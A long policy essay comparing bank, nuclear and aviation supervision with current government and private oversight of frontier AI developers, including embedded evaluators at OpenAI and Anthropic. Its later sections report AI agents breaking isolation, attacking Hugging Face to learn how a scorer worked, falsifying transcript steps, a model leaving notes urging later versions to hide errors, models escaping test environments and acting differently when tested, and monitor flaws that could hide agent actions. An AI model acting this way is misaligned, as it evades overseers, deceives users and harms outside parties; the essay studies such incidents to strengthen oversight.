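In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a compliance lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and Michael Silva, the senior Fed official responsible for Goldman, pressed her to change her conclusion. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014.

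Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman temporarily took over shares from the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet its capital requirements. Silva thought the deal was legal but "shady", and he wanted his team to question Goldman about it. After the meeting with Goldman, one of his colleagues suggested telling the bank that the team's questions were not necessarily criticism, to avoid discouraging it from disclosing similar deals. Concern about discouraging disclosure is legitimate, but it can also lead supervisors to apologise for doing their job.

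The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra entirely for her performance, not for raising concerns about a bank. Dudley defended his staff before a Senate committee that November but accepted that supervision could improve. Segarra's superiors could also reasonably argue that Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy was weak rather than missing, since the bank did have written material on conflicts, including a passage in its code of conduct.

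A federal judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, mainly because the whistleblower law she relied on covered violations of laws and regulations, and the Fed's guidance on such policies was advisory. No court decided who was right about Goldman or why she lost her job. The published extracts are a small part of what she recorded and come from one team at one bank. They are stronger evidence of how cautiously the team talked than of why the Fed dismissed her.

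In 2016 the Fed's Inspector General found that employees' willingness to share their views on large banks differed between Reserve Banks, and even between teams within the same Reserve Bank. So that willingness probably depends a lot on how individual managers respond to bad news.

### Written dissent and direct lines

An agency can give staff a formal way to disagree. At the NRC, employees who object to a draft decision can attach their reasons to it before a manager signs. Employees who object to an established position can file a "differing professional opinion", which is reviewed by a panel of people who weren't involved in the original decision. They can appeal if they lose.

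Michael Peck, the former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013 to argue that a newly discovered earthquake fault meant the plant no longer met the terms of its licence. The NRC rejected his opinion and then his appeal in 2014, concluding that the plant could withstand the fault's likely effects. The procedure still required the agency to answer him with technical reasons that others could examine. But it took more than a year, which would be too slow for a bank in trouble. Panels also take experts away from other work, and staff may fear that a manager will hold an objection against them.

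A simpler version would have suited SVB. Those who wanted to lower its rating in 2021 could have written one page explaining why they opposed the delay, and the officials who chose to wait would have had to sign a reply. This would have taken a few hours and recorded who made the decision and what evidence would change their minds.

Another remedy is to let inspectors contact the agency's leaders directly. This gets a warning past a timid or hostile manager, but leaders may hear only one side and spend time on trivial disputes, and middle managers lose authority if staff can freely bypass them. Direct contact also doesn't guarantee action. Senior officials received the SVB team's memo in December 2022, and the governors heard about the bank's losses in February, 24 days before it failed. Direct contact works better if leaders have to reply by a certain date.

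The Fed currently gives banks a clearer route to senior officials than it gives its own examiners. Guynn and Williams encourage a bank to contact a senior supervision official if staff depart from the operating principles. Examiners who find a material risk that existing tools don't address must raise it through the management chain. Banks need some protection against unreasonable examiners, but examiners may become more cautious if they know that only banks can go directly to a senior official.

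### Deadlines and publication

Agencies often set deadlines for firms to fix problems but neglect to set them for their own decisions. Suppose the Fed had required a decision on enforcement whenever an urgent finding stayed open for a year. SVB's oldest open urgent finding dated from 3 June 2020, so a decision would have been due in June 2021, 21 months before the bank failed. But that finding concerned weaknesses in computer security, and the first decision about liquidity would not have been due until November 2022. A 90-day limit on deciding whether to lower a rating would have helped more, because officials would have had to make the decision they postponed in November 2021 by about February 2022.

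Rules that trigger action automatically produce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that two of 100 large banks are heading for failure, and a trigger catches 90 percent of failing banks but also goes off at 10 percent of sound ones. It would flag about 12 banks, ten of them sound. Serious failures are rare enough that most alarms will be false even with a good trigger. These false alarms can do serious harm if the trigger restricts a bank's growth. If it only requires senior officials to decide within a month whether to act, they lead to ten unnecessary meetings, which is worth accepting to catch most failing banks. Staff may also avoid a deadline by not recording the finding that starts it, or by closing a finding before confirming that the repair works. Someone outside the team should therefore check a sample of closed findings and of concerns that never became findings.

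Publishing findings would put pressure on both the bank and the supervisor. Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that more openness could create the urgency that was missing at SVB. If investors had learned of the six liquidity findings in November 2021, they might have demanded changes while the bank could still make them cheaply.

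But the news might have started the run earlier. SVB's customers rushed to withdraw their money within a day of learning about its losses, and a published warning can cause a bank to fail that would otherwise have recovered. Publication would also make managers less willing to admit weaknesses to supervisors. The NRC can publish its inspection reports more safely, because public knowledge of a faulty valve does not make a reactor more dangerous.

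A bank regulator could still publish how many urgent findings are overdue across all large banks, and by how long, without naming any bank. That would put little pressure on individual banks, but it would let Congress and the public see whether supervisors were getting problems fixed.

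## The government bodies that oversee AI developers today

There is no public evidence that any government keeps technical staff permanently at a frontier developer to check its work. In the United States and the United Kingdom, developers voluntarily let government specialists test some models before release. The European Commission has had the power to demand information and access since 2 August 2026. Neither the public announcements of the American and British agreements nor the EU's AI Act mentions officials working at the companies, though the agreements may contain unpublished terms.

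The closest case may be in China. In 2019 the city of Hangzhou assigned officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba, which now trains the Qwen models. The officials' stated job was to help the companies deal with the government, not to check technical work.

### What the American centre can see

The main American body is a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies.

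Five developers have agreed to let the centre test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, which the centre has since updated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. The centre can test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses. The centre can also work in classified settings and bring in experts from other agencies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

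This is good access to models, but the announcement mentions no access to a developer's internal records, training runs or staff. Those can matter more than the finished model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and a government tester who first receives a model shortly before launch would be too late to prevent such an incident.

Testing is also harder for AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests would check only whether it had booked the right flight. Testers would have to read every step to find out whether it had made a serious mistake along the way.

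Voluntary testing can still get problems fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI said the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But the flaws were easy to repair and would have embarrassed the company if a criminal had found them first. A finding that required delaying a profitable model for three months would be a much harder test of a voluntary agreement.

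### Money and staff

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. A temporary federal loan provides about $5 million more a year, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or contractors. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegates had about that many employees for one company, while the centre deals with five developers and also tests Chinese models.

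Its staff are few but well qualified. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people in Washington widely regard them as some of the government's strongest technical talent. The staff include Paul Christiano, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI. However, NIST, the centre's parent institute, had lost about 420 employees by May 2025, mostly through voluntary departures. It did not say how many of them worked on AI.

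The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, June 2026). IFP estimates that basic evaluations would cost $26 million and that everything in the administration's own AI plan would cost about $84 million. Neither sum is meant to pay for staff stationed at developers.

### Three heads in four months

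Collin Burns became the centre's director in April 2026 and left after four days. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, a company it was in a dispute with, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. A Commerce official said that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run the centre since then, and it still had no permanent head in November.

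Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so many of the people who understand these models best have worked for one. If the government excludes all of those people from supervising AI developers, it will have few qualified candidates left. It has good reason to worry about a supervisor's loyalty to a former employer, but it could instead bar a director from decisions about that employer for a year or two, much as it already bars some bank examiners from taking jobs at the banks they supervised.

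The centre also stopped publishing its assessments in June. Administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop while they carried out a new executive order on AI security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements as well. The centre continued to test models and share results within government. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing.

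Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. But the centre could leave out those details and still publish which models it tested, how long it had to test them, and whether the developer fixed the problems it found. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public.

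### A shorter route to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. The three would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the centre.

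Reporting to the White House could make the centre more effective, because its testers would have far fewer people to persuade than Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had. The centre might also gain prominence and money. But its findings could embarrass a government that wants rapid AI development, and an informal reporting line leaves little record of who softened a finding or why. A rule requiring the White House to answer each serious finding in writing would keep much of the speed gained from having fewer people to persuade, and would make interference easier to detect.

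The arrangement also depends on who holds the jobs. Cairncross left in November, partly because Trump thought he lacked the credentials, according to a person quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is acting National Cyber Director until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

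### Who can block a model in Washington

Nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings, as Transformer points out. The June executive order left this unchanged. It set up a voluntary programme under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

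Other officials have strong powers and have used them. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, citing national security. The controls lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its results had little influence. A contest among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders settled the matter.

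The American government can therefore take a model off the market quickly, but the people who decide need not consult the people who tested it. This is a weakness in the reporting link as much as in the decision. Export controls, like closing a meat plant, are also too drastic for most problems, and the centre cannot impose a smaller penalty, such as a fine for withholding records.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as intended. They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply. If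 the companies choose and pay the auditors, leniency is a risk, as it was with the factory auditors Short and colleagues studied.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton leads it, together with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its stated purpose is to coordinate the government's work so that America keeps its lead in AI. Trump announced no inspectors or legal powers for it, but its members have some powers of their own. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, and the personnel office could help the centre hire specialists faster. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it could act quickly on a warning if it chose to.

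### The United Kingdom

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a budget of about £66 million a year, and says it employs more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the centre's money and more than three times its staff. The two budget ratios are reasonably consistent, because only Transformer counts the American loan.

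AISI pays more than the civil service normally can. It has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, combining an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance that can make up about half the total. Frontier developers pay experienced researchers far more, but AISI has still attracted people from several of them. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, previously worked at OpenAI.

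There seems to be no published figure for how many AISI staff leave each year. AISI has advertised many technical posts as fixed-term appointments of about two years, which suits researchers who want to return to industry. Some specialists extend their contracts or stay permanently, so AISI probably loses far fewer than the half it would lose each year if everyone left after a two-year contract. AISI also changed leaders in September 2025, when a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director.

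AISI has no legal right to access developers' models or information. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had still not given the institute access before release. Access has improved since then. AISI has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and has signed broader agreements with both companies and Google DeepMind. A developer can still decide how much time and information the institute gets, and could withdraw from an agreement with few legal consequences.

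Even so, the institute finds problems. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. Neither body can compel a developer to cooperate, so this difference suggests that money and staff matter. But companies choose what to publish in these documents, and some of the American results may be classified. The count also doesn't measure how serious the vulnerabilities were.

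AISI can pass what it learns to the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, and it publishes much of its research. It cannot order a developer to fix a flaw or delay a release. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, but Parliament has not passed such a law. Developers may show more to an institute that can't punish them, just as the FAA hoped pilots would be franker with NASA. But they can also ignore its advice when following it would be expensive.

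### The European Union

The European Commission has much stronger powers than either testing body. Its AI Office enforces the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models, and the strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents.

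These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Act gives the Commission a series of steps for enforcing them.

1. The Commission can demand documents and information, and can fine a developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if there is a possible systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
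3. The Commission can require the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million for refusing to give evaluators access. Smaller steps, such as demanding a document, are at least as useful. Neither the FAA's inspectors at Boeing nor the inspectors at the Boar's Head plant had such a full range of powers.

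The Commission can't see everything developers do. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't let officials enter a developer's offices, although the Commission's competition officials can enter a company's offices when they suspect a cartel. It is hard for officials to know which documents to request if they have never watched the company work. The rules apply to models placed on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far they cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

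The Commission has said that the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but far fewer assess frontier models, because the total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and several units promote AI research and its use by European industry. The Commission hired many of the technology specialists on contracts that normally last at most six years, so some would have to leave just as they became most experienced. It has also set aside about €9 million for outside technical help with safety evaluations, and a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The experts can advise and evaluate, but the Commission keeps the power to decide, much as the Air Force did with the Aerospace Corporation.

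It is too soon to judge how the Commission will use its powers. Most frontier developers are American, and the Trump administration has threatened trade measures over European fines on American technology companies. A developer might also respond to a demand by delaying a model's release in Europe or by not releasing it there. Officials who expect either reaction may prefer long discussions to a formal order, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors did with Silicon Valley Bank.

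### State law and outside auditors

American states have begun to set some rules of their own in the absence of federal ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so. The act as passed did not require developers to hire an outside auditor, because legislators had dropped an earlier provision requiring audits.

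California's SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns within the company. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The summaries cover only what the developer chose to assess and write down, and the law doesn't give the state a team to check whether they are right.

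### The three bodies and the five links

| Link | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Models that five developers agree to share, often before release | Models and some further information that developers agree to share | Documents, models and source code, which the Commission can demand by law |
| Recognise | Highly skilled staff, probably no more than a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff, many on short contracts | A minority of more than 125 staff, with outside experts |
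| Report | Informally to the White House, with no public assessments since June 2026 | To developers, ministers and security agencies, with much of its research published | Within the Commission, with formal alerts from the scientific panel |
| Decide | No power of its own; the Commerce Department can impose export controls | No power of its own | The Commission can order changes, or restrict or withdraw a model |
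| Correct | Developers make repairs voluntarily | Developers make repairs voluntarily | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, available only since August 2026 |

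## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who have checked safety from inside AI developers are private evaluators. They have no public authority, and a developer that dislikes their conclusions can choose not to invite them back. But they have searched for problems in the developers' offices, using the developers' own systems and questioning their staff, so their work in 2026 is the closest available evidence of what a government team would find there and what would hinder it.

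### Testing the monitoring systems

AI developers use their own models as agents in research and programming, and run monitoring systems to catch agents that misbehave. In March 2026 the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses in some of its monitoring systems. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

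METR repeated the exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. Each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI gave them access to its internal code, documentation and some technical staff. It also escorted them on site and lent them devices that stayed on the premises. They too found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

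In each of two exercises, one or two people found serious gaps within three weeks, so skilled outsiders can evidently see and recognise problems at these companies quickly. It is less clear how many problems remained. Outsiders had hardly examined these systems before, so evaluators may find less on later visits. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring during the exercise there, so its own engineers might have found some of the flaws a few months later.

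What happened next is harder to check, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose where it had done so. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the repairs. At Davis-Besse, the NRC also accepted the company's word that it had cleaned the vessel head.

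### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by launching tens of thousands of AI agents, each with the task of breaking into a piece of test software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and that agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents seem to have attacked it mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

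Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had originally planned only one two-day visit. It invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning, that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. To check whether any agents were missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant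 messages. A sample of 100 is a fairly strong check, because if missing agents had written 5 percent of the messages, the sample would include none of theirs only about 0.6 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

Other limits were harder to overcome:

- The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
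- They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data, though they could ask for more, and OpenAI several times provided it.
- Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice, and it expects that others remain.
- More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained steps that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The team found no successful large-scale falsification but could not rule it out.

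Managers at the Upper Big Branch mine falsified records by keeping two sets of books. At an AI developer, the AI system under investigation may be able to alter the evidence without any employee knowing. Before relying on the developer's records, an overseer would need to know which ones the system could access.

The most important limit was the scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. They excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also ended the review period on 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, although agents later compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The report therefore contains little about OpenAI's conduct, though it explains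 the agents' conduct in great detail.

A government can pursue the excluded questions without the company's consent. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the state can ask the court to make the company hand over records, which METR cannot do.

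### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who could verify that it was following its stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, though Nadella warned against letting a few entities control oversight.

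The promise resembles the NRC's access rule for resident inspectors, but that rule is a legal duty and concerns a physical site. At a software company, where one engineer may see the training code and another only the sales figures, "employee-like access" could mean almost anything. Charnock and colleagues give it a useful meaning: evaluators should see what the company's own staff see when they do similar risk assessments, or what its senior alignment researchers see. (Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend.)

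Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's, including watching models during training, following the decisions that shape them and speaking directly to staff. Anthropic planned to appoint other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

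Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, this would come to $400 million a year between them, about 27 times the American government centre's budget. It is unclear how much of this would pay for people checking Anthropic. Anthropic describes the investment as building capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as money for AI safety. Accenture also promised a "dedicated team" without giving its size or start date.

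The plan is ambitious, but it will be difficult to judge until an evaluator asks for something that Anthropic would prefer not to show. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic has also had incidents in which Claude models got out of cybersecurity test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. METR was investigating these incidents by early October, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

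### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it also presented as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will send six people to OpenAI for four months, the largest team whose size is public. It will examine four claims by OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has good reason to want training records as well as the finished model. Its earlier research with OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI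 safety*. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised later versions to hide errors from users.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This makes Goodfire more of a technical adviser than an overseer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

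The programme is much larger than the summer's visits. Apollo's team alone will provide 24 person-months if everyone works full-time, compared with about three for the three earlier engagements combined. Two resident inspectors provide 24 person-months in a year. METR will also be able to query saved copies of the model from different points in its training, and will set its own priorities within the chosen run. It had less scope to do either during the Hugging Face investigation.

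Even a larger team with good access faces technical limits. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the tested settings. Watching how a company uses its models should help, because real use is one of the settings that matter most.

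### What Apollo may see, hear and publish

Apollo's published terms are the most detailed of the four. The table compares them with the position of a resident inspector at an American nuclear plant. Its sources are Mowshowitz, who quotes Apollo at length, and UA.News.

| Question | Resident inspector | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the access come from? | Federal regulation | An agreement with OpenAI |
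| What can the team look into? | Anything that affects the plant's safety | Four agreed claims, about particular models and periods |
| Whom can it question? | Workers and managers across the plant | Employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| What if someone else comes forward? | The worker can talk privately or write anonymously | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
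| What can the firm hold back? | Little, once the inspector meets the security and radiation rules | Material that is impractical to provide, or that OpenAI withholds for security or to protect intellectual property |
| What does the public learn? | The NRC publishes reports every quarter | Apollo publishes two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |

Apollo did win some protection. OpenAI agreed not to withhold or redact something merely because it is unfavourable. If redactions weaken the published evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can explain how. This improves on the monitoring exercise in July, when the evaluators could not disclose redactions at all.

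Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

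This rule has some merit, because engineers can be mistaken and a report that repeats office gossip would be unfair. But asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI roughly what an engineer said, which may be enough to identify them.

The rule on unauthorised employees is a greater obstacle. An employee who is worried about a training run, but whom OpenAI has not approved, cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo without the company's involvement. Even a company choosing in good faith may well not think to authorise the people with the most worrying information.

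### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

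OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved beforehand, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

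The company also has commercial secrets to protect. CNA reports that AI developers worry that evaluators who learn how they train models could take the knowledge to a rival. Attackers could also steal secrets through an evaluator's own computers. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on company devices is a sensible way to reduce this risk, and it puts little burden on them.

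Secrecy is also a reasonable argument against opening all of Slack to assessors, which would expose private conversations and unrelated products. But without any messages, assessors have to rely on finished documents and arranged interviews. OpenAI could have offered the channels in which staff discuss the training run under review. That would have been closer to what its own safety researchers see, and therefore closer to the pledge.

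The restrictions on interviews are harder to justify. OpenAI already controls publication through redaction and attestation, so an unapproved employee who talked to Apollo would not put secrets into a public report. The employee might reveal an unrelated secret to Apollo, but OpenAI could address that with a confidentiality agreement, without knowing who had talked.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for making the agreements voluntarily and choosing credible partners, but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. The agreements give outsiders much more time and better technical access than they had in the summer, but still much less freedom to talk to staff than an employee has. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the terms could improve.

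### The dismissed researchers

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they were worried that the company was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident. After the November announcement he called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

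Boise State Public Radio does not give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. On the underlying dispute about access, the company says the November agreements are a start and that it intends to go further.

Korbak's description of the programme fits the terms Apollo has published, although people who have lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. He also knew from experience what outside investigators needed. The gap between the pledge and the terms doesn't show whether OpenAI dismissed the three because of their views. The reason for Carmen Segarra's dismissal from the New York Fed is similarly uncertain.

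The dismissals could hinder the evaluators, whatever the reason for them. METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had assembled the data, and spoke to nine of them in some depth. The new assessors have lost at least one contact who had done this before. Employees who believe, rightly or wrongly, that colleagues were dismissed for supporting outside scrutiny will probably be more careful about what they say in interviews.

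### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic said it was doing this because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. They wrote that a frontier developer should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, that the evaluator should do no other significant business with such companies, and that it should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

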